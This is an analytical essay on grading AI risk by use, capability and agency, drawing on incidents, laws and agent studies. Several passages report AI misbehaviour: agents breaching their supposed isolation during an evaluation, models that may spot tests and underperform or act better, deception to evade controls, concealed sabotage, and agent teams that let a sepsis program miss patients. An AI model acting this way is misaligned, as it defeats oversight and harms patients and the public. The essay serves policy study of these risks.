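Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, and that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. A stricter grade might have made stopping the default, but someone would still have had to recognise the alert as serious.

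US state laws had a similar problem in how they applied. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They doubt that the Hugging Face breach clearly meets all these conditions. Reports are most useful before a catastrophe, so it makes little sense to require them only when one has happened or is visibly closer. Legislators could fix this without changing which models the laws cover.

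Grading by agency would have given these models the right grade only if the grader had doubted their isolation. A grader would have scored them before the incident, when OpenAI believed that it had isolated them, and a system in a closed environment gets a low score for efficacy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. Agency seems the best variable in hindsight because the models pursued a goal over many steps and no human approved their actions.

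### Sexual deepfake apps

"Nudifier" apps turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude image of the person in it. One of them, DeepNude, drew worldwide attention in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The original Act still only required people who published such images to disclose that they were artificial, which does little to help someone whose classmates are sharing them.

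Capability thresholds miss these apps completely, because the image models behind them can't attack a network or help with a weapon, and some run on a home computer. Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. Almost any good image model can produce a realistic human body and a realistic likeness, so a threshold for this ability would put a medical illustrator's software in the same grade as a nudifier. The two differ in what people use them for and in which requests they refuse, and capability thresholds measure neither.

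The companies usually reply that their thresholds are meant only for catastrophe and that usage policies deal with other harms. A narrow catastrophe policy is reasonable, but this defense depends on the other policies working. xAI's usage policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people when, early in 2026, users of Grok, its assistant on the social media platform X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026).

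The EU responded by adding a ban to the Digital Omnibus, and the ban took effect on 2 December. The new text, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), covers child sexual abuse material and realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A company that violates the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

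The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) divides the ban into three parts. Nobody may sell a system in the EU for the purpose of creating such material, sell one without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, or use one to create it. A ban based only on the seller's purpose would have covered DeepNude but not Grok, which xAI offered as a general assistant. The requirement for safety measures fills that gap in the EU's use-based list by regulating what a system will produce when someone asks, regardless of its intended purpose.

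This episode supports the claim that lists can be amended quickly. Negotiators agreed on the ban on 7 May, within months of the scandal. But the timing was lucky, because the Omnibus was already under negotiation. Slaughter and May note that the Commission cannot extend the list of banned practices itself and would have to propose new legislation each time. A ban also needs enforcement, and The Brussels Times reports that 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns in November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for it. The long absence of nudifiers from the list was a failure in how lawmakers applied use tiers, and they had known about the apps since before they wrote the list.

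### Cheap models and ordinary attacks

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks by people using AI. According to CyberScoop's account, attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were of familiar types but faster, cheaper and more persistent, and the agency said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

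OpenAI's Critical threshold is about attacks on well-protected targets, but most criminals can attack badly protected ones instead. Suppose a gang has a 1 in 200 chance of breaking into a badly protected firm. If its members try 100 firms a month by hand, they succeed about once every two months. If cheap AI agents try 10,000 firms a month with the same skill, the gang breaks into about 50. The harm grows a hundredfold, although no single attack is more sophisticated.

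A company could respond by setting a capability threshold for cheap, large-scale attacks. Capability thresholds can include cost, as in a Google DeepMind threshold for automated research that Pistillo quotes. But people have already downloaded the open models. A higher grade would put duties on developers who can no longer withdraw those copies, and attackers would ignore any duties placed on them. With resold access, a developer can still watch for suspicious accounts and close them.

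Compute thresholds can also miss a small "student" model trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can acquire many of the teacher's abilities, but Slaughter and May point out that EU guidance does not count the teacher's training compute towards the student's total. They add that a specialised model for finding software flaws could be very risky and still escape the systemic-risk rules, which apply only to general-purpose models. Both are problems with how the grading is applied, because directly testing what these models can do would give them a higher grade.

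The reply that thresholds are meant for catastrophes is more convincing for these attacks than for deepfakes. If basic precautions stop nearly all such attacks, spending on firms' security will probably do more good than another rule for developers. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for defending the points of attack applies well here.

Many small harms can add up to a large one. California's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage applies to a single incident, so two thousand separate breaches costing $1 million each would not meet it, even though they would do $2 billion in damage. A law could count related incidents together and still grade models by capability.

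Use tiers do no better, because the attackers don't declare a purpose. An agency scale would at least take the automation into account, but regulators would again have nobody to enforce the resulting duties against.

### Capable models in harmless jobs

Capability thresholds also grade low-risk uses too high. When an advertising firm uses one of the most capable models to draft slogans, the model's knowledge of pathogens is irrelevant. The developer's safeguards still apply to the firm, because the grade is based on the model's capabilities, not the firm's use of it.

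These safeguards have drawbacks. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra needs extra computing, and filters block some harmless requests. When dangerous requests are rare, filters can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose people send a model a billion requests a week, of which 1,000 seek help with a weapon. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.1% of everything else stops 950 dangerous requests and about a million harmless ones. Most of the people it wrongly blocks will probably be biologists, doctors and security staff, whose questions most resemble the dangerous ones.

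Defenders of capability thresholds can accept these figures, because a million refused questions are a nuisance, while one successful biological attack could kill a great many people. Developers can also reduce the nuisance by exempting trusted users, as Anthropic does. To do this, they consider who is asking and why, so deployment context adjusts a grade that capability has set. No capability threshold could separate slogans from pathogens when the same model handles both, but also considering deployment context can make the resulting over-grading much less harmful.

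Lawmakers meant the compute threshold to cover only the most powerful models, but the law firm Slaughter and May warns that the Commission could be inundated as more and more models exceed it. This is a problem with how the threshold is applied, and the Commission can raise the figure without a new law.

Whether the grade is too high also depends on the safeguard. Screening every request from the advertising firm achieves little, but protecting the model's weights against theft makes sense however harmless the firm's slogans are.

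## Which variable can be measured before harm occurs

The Hugging Face breach showed that even a suitable variable is of little use if the grade comes too late. Grading use requires a description of the product, grading capability requires test results, and grading agency requires a running system, so how early a system can be graded depends on the variable.

### How reliably people can classify uses

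Officials often know what a system is for before anyone runs it. The Australian government knew in 2015 that Robodebt would raise debts against people who had received benefits, so a law that graded systems by use could have applied to it before the first letter went out. It is less clear how reliably people can grade a system from a description of its use.

In March 2023, the German organisation appliedAI sorted 106 AI systems used in companies by risk, following the drafts of the EU AI Act. In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), it rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Many of the unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment or law enforcement. These results are now mainly of historical interest. According to appliedAI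 Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, the analysis did not consider the exemption for minor roles in Article 6(3).

A newer study, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, classified the riskiest use offered by each of 628 German AI startups after the Act had entered into force. The institute combined legal expertise with a language model and checked the results by hand. It could not classify 69 startups, or 11%. Of the other 559, 25% were high-risk, 26% had transparency duties and 48% were low-risk. The high-risk share of the whole sample would be 23% if none of the unclear cases were high-risk and 34% if all of them were.

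That range is much narrower than in 2023, but the two samples differ too much to attribute all of the improvement to the Act's final wording. Having few unclear cases also doesn't guarantee many correct ones, because a confident classification can be wrong.

*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) measures errors more directly, by having an AI system classify generated scenarios whose tier is already known. For the high-risk tier, it reports a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.82. For every 100 high-risk scenarios, the classifier would miss 12 and wrongly label about 19 from other tiers as high-risk. Limited and minimal risk were harder to tell apart, and a few keywords could move a scenario from one to the other. Real products are probably harder to classify because their descriptions aren't written to illustrate a legal category.

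The European Commission's draft guidelines include examples of high-risk systems from various sectors, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026). These examples should settle some doubtful cases, but they help only providers that want to classify their systems correctly.

### When providers judge their own exemption

EU lawmakers defined the tiers in the abstract, but providers and deployers will have to assess the risks themselves when they classify particular systems, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out. A provider avoids the high-risk duties if it decides that its system plays only a minor role in a decision, so it has a financial reason to decide that.

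Suppose compliance costs €200,000 and the authorities examine one in fifty claimed exemptions. A false claim then saves money on average unless the penalty for being caught exceeds €10 million (50 × €200,000). If the authorities examined one claim in five, a penalty of just over €1 million would be enough. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how often the authorities inspect, and the duty to register exempted systems at least gives inspectors a list to choose from.

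Nobody can yet say how often providers will misuse the exemption, because the duties it removes don't apply until December 2027. Some providers will make honest mistakes. A small firm without a lawyer, for example, may wrongly claim the exemption or spend money on duties it doesn't have.

### The "zone of ambiguity" in capability tests

Capability tests should be harder for a company to skew in its favour, because a model either completes a task or fails. In biology, however, Anthropic has found that the results no longer settle how risky its models are. It says the models are in a "zone of ambiguity", where it can't make a strong argument either that the risk is low or that it is high.

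Failing Anthropic's quick tests of biology knowledge was good evidence that a model posed little risk, because a model that doesn't know the relevant biology can hardly guide a beginner through making a weapon. The company's models now pass most of these tests. A pass is much weaker evidence of high risk, because making a weapon also takes materials and practical skill, which the tests don't measure.

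To find out whether a model helps with practical work, researchers have to run trials in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If a trial takes nine months and a company releases a model every three, the result applies to a model three releases old. A finding that the old model was dangerous would still be useful, since a more capable successor would probably be dangerous too, but a reassuring finding would be little evidence that the current model is safe.

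A company can deal with the ambiguity by applying safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did in May 2025. That is harder for a regulator, which may have to justify the cost of the safeguards to a developer that disagrees.

Cyber capability is easier to measure because the test can closely resemble the harmful task. In the AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, the fastest successful attack took only about five hours. But testing can itself cause harm, as it did in the Hugging Face breach.

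Scores also depend on how the testers set up the model. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* asks evaluators to disclose which tools the model had, which software ran it, how they tried to bring out its abilities and what resources they used. Without these details, a regulator can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or an inadequate test.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. A model that does could perform below its ability and get too low a capability grade, or behave better than usual and make tests of its conduct too reassuring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects this awareness to increase as models improve.

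### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The measure comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A lower number means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69.

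Pachocki argues that most surprising new abilities come from better prediction, so perplexity can reveal progress even when no one knows which abilities to test for. In the central passage, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but admits he does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

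Perplexity is attractive because a developer can calculate it during training, long before release, using only the model and some text the model hasn't seen. It also has one advantage over training compute, since it reflects gains from better algorithms as well as from more computing power.

Comparing log-perplexity between companies requires an adjustment, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each model's values of −ln *p* add up to 1,000. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,400 tokens and the other's splits it into 2,000, their log-perplexities are 0.71 and 0.50. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would bind Anthropic sooner. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment isn't hard. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would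 remove most of the problem, as long as everyone used the same text.

A more serious weakness is that perplexity leaves out everything a developer does after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models became far more useful over that period, mostly through later training and the shift to reasoning models. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have missed most of that progress. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so the measure may be more informative now, though OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text to measure with.

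Perplexity is also a poor guide to any particular harm. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. A regulator who learned that a model had reached 0.69 would still not know whether it could help with a pathogen.

Developers trying to stay within a perplexity limit would have a reason to make their models look worse at prediction. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because it assigns zero probability to a letter that appears, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but there are probably subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code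 and data, and perhaps to retrain a model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. They still favour the proposal, because a limit with small loopholes would slow development and companies could improve the standard over time.

That seems right for a limit on how fast the field moves, which is what Pachocki proposed. In grading risk, perplexity has much the same role as training compute, since it can show which models need a closer look.

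### What people can observe about agency

Before an agent is released, an inspector can list its tools and permissions and read the code that connects them to the model. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring autonomy from this code alone, which is cheaper and safer than running the agent. An inspector can tell from the code how much freedom users can give the agent, but can't see how much they actually give it until they start using it.

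The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed data from late 2025 and early 2026. Part of the data came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where researchers could follow whole sessions. The rest was a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message) by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models.

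| What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Typical length of unattended work in Claude Code | About 45 seconds |
| Length exceeded by only one stretch of work in 1,000 | Under 25 minutes in autumn 2025, over 45 minutes by January 2026 |
| Sessions in which users approved every action automatically | About 20% for new users, over 40% after 750 sessions |
| Stretches of work that users interrupted | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
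| Tool calls with at least one apparent safeguard | 80% |
| Tool calls with a human apparently involved | 73% |
| Tool calls that appeared irreversible | 0.8% |

These numbers are easy to misread. Experienced users let Claude run without approval twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic concludes that they have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The length of unattended work is also ambiguous, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner without having any less freedom. In this sample, 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions.

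A human was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes might be harder to spot. These figures are probably too high, because Claude did the classifying and manual checks showed that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic could also see only single actions by other companies' agents, so it couldn't tell whether a person reviewed the work later, or whether an apparent financial trade was real or part of a test.

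Anthropic argues from these results that regulators should not require a human to approve every action. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the interruption figures partly support it, at least for programming, where people can test the work before releasing it. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

Outsiders have much less information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, collected public information on 30 prominent agents and asked the developers for corrections, but did not test the agents. It found no information for 227 of its 1,350 entries, including 135 of the 240 on safety. Twelve agents either offered no way to monitor usage or only notified users when they reached a limit. Four agents worked on their own but had no documented way to stop them. According to the University of Cambridge's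 *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

Staufer and colleagues also tried to place each agent on a five-level scale, from level 1, where the user directs every step, to level 5, where the user only watches. Many products didn't fit on a single level. Perplexity's ordinary search was at level 2 and its "deep research" mode at level 5. A business that builds an agent with HubSpot's tools works at levels 1 to 3 while designing it, but the finished agent can run at level 5, where a database change can start it when nobody is present.

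A user can change an agent's autonomy in a moment. Claude Code, for example, asks for approval of each action by default, but a programmer can turn these requests off. An agency grade that was correct may therefore become wrong within minutes, even though the model, the code and the stated purpose have not changed.

Regulators could avoid this instability by grading the most permissive setting a product allows. They could assign that grade before release, and it would stay the same until the developer changed the product, but a cautious programmer's agent would get the same grade as one left running overnight. Grading the default setting would be fairer to cautious users but easy to exploit, since a developer could ship an agent that asks permission for everything by default and put the switch to disable this on the first screen.

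### Cost, timing, stability and gaming

| Variable | Cost | Timing | Stability | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Low | Stated purpose before sale; actual use only afterwards | Changes when a customer finds a new use | Easy, because the provider writes the description |
| Capability | Low for automated tests, high for laboratory trials | Before release, except for slow trials | Fairly stable for one model, but better tools can raise it | Harder, though weak testing can hide abilities |
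| Agency | Low for permissions and code, high for monitoring | Permissions before release; behaviour only afterwards | Can change with one setting | Easy if the grade depends on default settings |

Stated use is the easiest variable to check and one of the earliest available, and it is often enough for openly declared uses such as welfare or hiring. Capability is the best variable to measure when the test closely resembles the harm, as in hacking, but a poor one when a realistic test takes longer than the time between model releases. Agency is the hardest to measure in advance, because a user the developer has never met may decide how much the system has.

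For all three variables, early evidence tends to be the easiest to manipulate or the furthest from the harm. A provider can write a harmless statement of purpose in an afternoon, but faking a year of customer usage records is much harder. Heim and Koessler expected variables closer to risk to be harder to measure. Delay is a large part of the difficulty, because by the time usage records exist, some of the people in them may already have lost a job or a benefit.

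## Whether the variables can be separated, and schemes that combine them

If capability and agency always rose together, a regulator could test a model before release and skip the harder job of finding out how much freedom its users will give it. If they can vary independently, the regulator can learn little about agency from a capability test, so it has to measure both and decide how to combine them.

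### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. It describes five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. Its running example is a request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level | User's role | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request |
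| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan; the user edits it, keeps some tasks and can take over any of the agent's |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work; the user comments and can pause it, but cannot take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and asks for permission only in specified risky situations |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything while the user watches |

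The model, the tools, the computer and the request are the same at every level. A developer could therefore move an agent from level 5 to level 2 by redesigning how it interacts with its user, without retraining the model.

A system that can do very little can also run with little supervision. An agent that can only use a calculator, for example, may run in the background all day unsupervised. Robodebt was a real case of very simple software with little supervision.

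These examples show that the two variables can be separated, but not how often companies keep them separate once a more capable model makes supervision seem like a waste of time.

### How capable systems gain agency anyway

The opposing view is that agency grows out of capability whether or not anyone plans it. Chan and colleagues' idea of emergent agency is one version of this view. *Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) gives an example from medicine. Earlier diagnostic tools worked within fixed bounds, while newer ones built on general-purpose models can query data, combine it and produce new analyses by themselves. The tools still serve the same purpose, so a grade based on use would not have changed.

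The newer tools' access to the data is partly a design choice, because someone had to connect them. But there was little reason to give an older tool that access, because it could not have done much with it. Greater capability makes agency more useful, and competition then pushes companies to grant it.

People also stop checking systems that are usually right. Engin and Hand describe clinical software that starts out giving advice but ends up making the decisions in practice because clinicians rarely override it, even though nobody has changed the software or its permissions. Review can lapse, too, when there is too much output to check. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each output, one person can check 96 in an eight-hour day. If a faster model produces 1,000 a day, more than nine in ten go unchecked, although the company may never have decided to give up review.

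Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil take a middle position in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026). They compare an AI agent to an employee who can do a job alone but still needs a manager's approval. Reviewers first rate the agent's capability on a five-level scale, which sets the most autonomy it may have. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, and if it isn't, move down one level at a time until it is. If the risk is still too high when the agent acts only on explicit human instructions, the company has to redesign the application.

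This is sensible advice, but companies do not always follow it. Nor did the state of Michigan, which let its error-prone MiDAS system make fraud findings unsupervised. A regulator who inferred autonomy from capability would have assumed that such an unreliable system was closely supervised. Capability is a poor substitute for measuring agency, especially when an incompetent system operates unsupervised.

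### When agents work together

Two studies from autumn 2026 changed how agents were organised while keeping the model and the task the same. Both found large differences that grading each agent separately would miss.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. The single agent and the team each had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because reaching 95% meant catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which would have cost at least $1,445 per patient. The results therefore show which goal the agents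 put first.

Capability did not predict how much safety a team would lose compared with a single agent. In the first task, with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the 28 cases than the single agent's, missing 16 or 17 more patients. The gap was about 35 points for two Claude Opus models and no more than 5 for the two least capable models. But in a second task, a news recommender that had to balance gaining views against limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

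Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on one part, and teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real data and see whom it missed. Teams were also less likely to try to fix the problem when they did see it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation worked less well for the recommender. All the models came from Anthropic, and another Claude model labelled the transcripts.

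Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one programmer who was responsible for the whole system's safety and allowed to change anyone's code. In an earlier study of AI consultancies and software teams, Anthropic found that teams' solutions were less ethical than a single agent's but more effective, so companies may have a commercial reason to use teams anyway.

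*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinator acting for everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent. The groups shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for merging software changes, or a joint order or booking. Across 77 scenarios and up to five models, the teams did worse on average than the coordinator in all four settings, even when the agents could message each other.

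In the computing task, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a coordinator. Larger teams were more passive. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. In the clinic, many urgent patients missed their deadline even though the information was available. When the facts arrived in pieces, Opus 5 teams missed some patients, and in 80% of those cases at least one agent had all the facts about the urgency by the end.

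The best remedy depended on the setting. A team lead helped with the computing budget but made almost no difference to group orders when it only controlled the checkout. In group orders, agents often committed to an order before reading a message they had already been sent. When the checkout was blocked until agents had read their messages, 73% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun unchanged.

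These results pose a problem for grading by agency. A coordinator controls the entire budget or calendar, so a scale that scores agents one at a time would probably rate it above any member of a team, yet the coordinator usually did better than the team. Splitting control among less powerful agents is not automatically safer, although a coordinator that went badly wrong could harm everyone at once. Paliskara and colleagues mostly measured unfinished jobs, missed appointments and ignored requests, rather than disasters.

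A regulator could grade the whole group as one system. That works for a software team that one company set up. It is much harder when the agents of fifty patients meet in a clinic's booking system, because no single company chose the combination or can easily take responsibility for it.

### Expected harm with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how the variables fit together:

expected harm = cases × error rate × share of errors not caught × cost per error

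The number of cases depends on the system's reach, and the harm an error causes depends on where people use the system, so both belong to deployment context. The error rate depends partly on capability, and the share of errors that nobody catches depends partly on agency.

Suppose a benefits agency uses a simple model to score claims, and a software company uses a capable agent to maintain its code.

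| System | Cases a year | Error rate | Errors not caught | Cost per error | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit scorer | 400,000 | 20% | 90% | €3,000 | €216 million |
| Agent, with useful review | 10,000 | 2% | 50% | €20,000 | €2 million |
| Agent, with poor review | 10,000 | 2% | 90% | €20,000 | €3.6 million |
| Agent, with poor review and critical systems | 10,000 | 2% | 90% | €1 million | €180 million |

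The benefit scorer does 108 times as much harm as the well-reviewed agent, although it is less capable and has less agency. Giving the agent access to critical systems raises the harm fiftyfold, while the decline in review less than doubles it. That comparison depends on how good the review was to begin with. If reviewers had been catching 99% of errors, a fall to 10% would have multiplied the harm by 90.

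If each of the agent's tasks also carried a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster costing a trillion euros, that would add an expected €1 million per task, or €10 billion a year. This is far more than everything in the table combined, so adding a single probability that nobody has measured would reverse the ranking.

That probability implies roughly a 1% chance of a trillion-euro disaster each year at this one company. If a thousand companies ran the same agent, they would cause about ten such disasters a year, so the figure is too high for the coding agents in use now. But the well-reviewed agent does more expected harm than the benefit scorer even at a much lower probability, as long as the chance of disaster is above about one in 47 million per task.

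Testing cannot settle whether the true chance is above or below that. To be 95% confident that it is lower, testers would need to see about 140 million tasks without a disaster, which would take this company 14,000 years. Even then, they could infer little from the results about a later model that could break into well-protected networks. The estimate has to come from arguments about what future systems might do, and informed people disagree enormously about that.

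The choice of a main variable therefore depends partly on how much weight someone gives to rare catastrophes, and two people could agree on every figure in the table but choose differently. Someone who puts the chance of disaster near zero has good reason to start with use, the source of most of the ordinary harm in this example, while someone who thinks one in a million is about right for the next generation of models will want to start with capability and agency.

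Expected cost also counts equal losses as the same even when their effects differ. A wrongful debt of €3,000 may cause one family to lose its home and another to miss a holiday.

### Anthropic's mixed threshold

Anthropic's current policy lists its thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and one of them depends heavily on usage. It covers high-stakes settings where AI may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The threshold has three conditions: people rely on the system heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals on its own and conceal what it is doing. Together, these must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

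Reliance and access are part of the deployment context, independent pursuit of goals is agency, and skill at concealment is a capability. The same model could cross the threshold while helping to train its successor but not while drafting adverts. Anthropic's thresholds for weapons do not vary with how a model is deployed.

In the near term, Anthropic expects this threshold to matter most for systems that large AI companies use internally, since these might manipulate how their successors are trained or the evidence about their safety. The EU's use tiers may miss such systems altogether. The mixed threshold also helps to identify safeguards that reduce the risk without changing a model's abilities, such as limiting what it can access, reviewing its code or monitoring its behaviour.

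Requiring several conditions at once avoids a lot of over-grading, but it also gives a company more ways to argue that a system doesn't meet the threshold. The policy puts no numbers on "extensive" access or "moderate" capacity, and Anthropic makes the judgement itself. A related rule is easier to check because it depends on use, which an outside reviewer could confirm. It requires Anthropic's Risk Reports to cover any internal model that the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

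Nobody can test this threshold against the harm it is meant to prevent, because that harm has not happened. Near misses offer some evidence, and the Hugging Face breach suggests that this threshold shares a weakness with agency scales. Adding access as a criterion helps only if the assessor asks what the system could reach when the controls fail.

### Scales first, categories second

Engin and Hand would place a system on three continuous scales before putting it into a category. The scales are decision authority (who really decides), process autonomy (how far the system runs without human control) and accountability (who answers for the outcome, and how people can challenge it). Regulators or companies would then choose cut-offs to suit the setting and watch for systems moving towards them. Doctors similarly combine height and weight into a body mass index, with thresholds of 25 for "overweight"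 and 30 for "obese".

This would have helped with the Dutch risk model, which flagged families to officials without giving reasons. An honest assessment would have rated the model's real authority above its formal role and its accountability very low. A list of the model's tools and permissions would not have shown either.

However, none of the scales measures how much damage a mistake does, so they might not separate Robodebt from software that sends library fines. Whoever sets the cut-offs would need to consider the use first.

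Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, find the idea attractive but hard to put into practice, because it depends on measuring the scales accurately and setting the thresholds well. Engin and Hand recognise the related danger that companies will be unsure of their duties if categories change too often. A company would find it hard to plan if it could move into a stricter category whenever its staff began to trust a system more, and it might prefer not to find out whether their trust had grown.

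### Adding up a score

Other schemes do produce a single grade. *Recursive Governance*, the framework for financial agents, scores impact (I) from 1 to 10, autonomy (A) from 1 to 5, and access to tools (T) up to a maximum of 20. It combines them as

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

The highest possible score is 38. An agent needs 28.5 for the top tier and 15.2 for the middle one.

Multiplying impact by autonomy avoids the problem with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix, which in effect adds its two factors. Capping the tool score is also sensible because it stops a harmless agent with sixty read-only tools from outranking one that trades shares.

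But the formula overstates how much human approval reduces risk. If a person approves every action, autonomy is 1, and even an agent with the highest impact and the most tools scores only 14 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20), which puts it in the lowest tier. In effect, the formula counts the risk from impact as four fifths lower with approval than with full autonomy. In the invented benefits agency, officials caught one error in ten. The Dutch risk model, whose flags all went to an official, would probably have scored between 3 and 4 out of 38.

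The result also depends on weights that nobody derived from data. If both weights were 0.5 and the tiers stayed at the same percentages of the maximum, the high-impact agent with human approval would score 15 against a new cut-off of 14 and move up to the middle tier, though it would be no more dangerous than before. Individual ratings matter as much. One of the framework's examples, an agent that reports on a bank's capital, scores 29 and is in the top tier. If the business had rated its impact 9 instead of 10, the agent would have scored 26.6 and dropped to the middle tier. The head of the business line assigns that rating, subject to the chief risk officer's signature, and has an obvious reason to prefer the lower number.

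The framework also tracks which agents depend on which, and blocks every agent downstream of one that fails its test. In a simulation of 17 invented agents, one agent's failure blocked exactly the six that depended on that agent. This result confirms that the rule works as intended, but it isn't evidence that the scores track harm. The rule also would not catch the problem in the sepsis teams if each programmer's part passed its own test, because no failure would trigger it. *Recursive Governance* itself lists harm from agents that each pass their tests as a gap in traditional risk management.

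### Taking the highest score

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve unweighted dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility, data sensitivity and the number of people it could harm. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, as does the highest of the five autonomy levels. The framework also calculates an average, but this never changes the tier, because the average can reach the medium-risk cut-off only if some dimension has already scored at least 2.

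A low score on one dimension therefore cannot offset a high score on another. A decision-support tool, for example, averages 1.42 but reaches the top tier because it handles regulated data. The Dutch model would have reached that tier for the same reason if anyone had treated it as an agent. The grade would have been right, but its basis would not have matched the worst damage, which came from reclaimed payments rather than leaked records.

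The drawback is that the framework grades too many agents as high-risk. An agent with an independent 10% chance of scoring 3 on each of twelve dimensions would have a 72% chance of being graded high-risk. Of the seven kinds of agent the framework scores as examples, four are high-risk, three are medium and none is low. The framework's stated reason for this strictness is that early warnings encourage developers to build in safeguards. That is reasonable for a company reviewing a dozen agents, but a regulator who graded most agents as high-risk would still have to decide which to inspect first.

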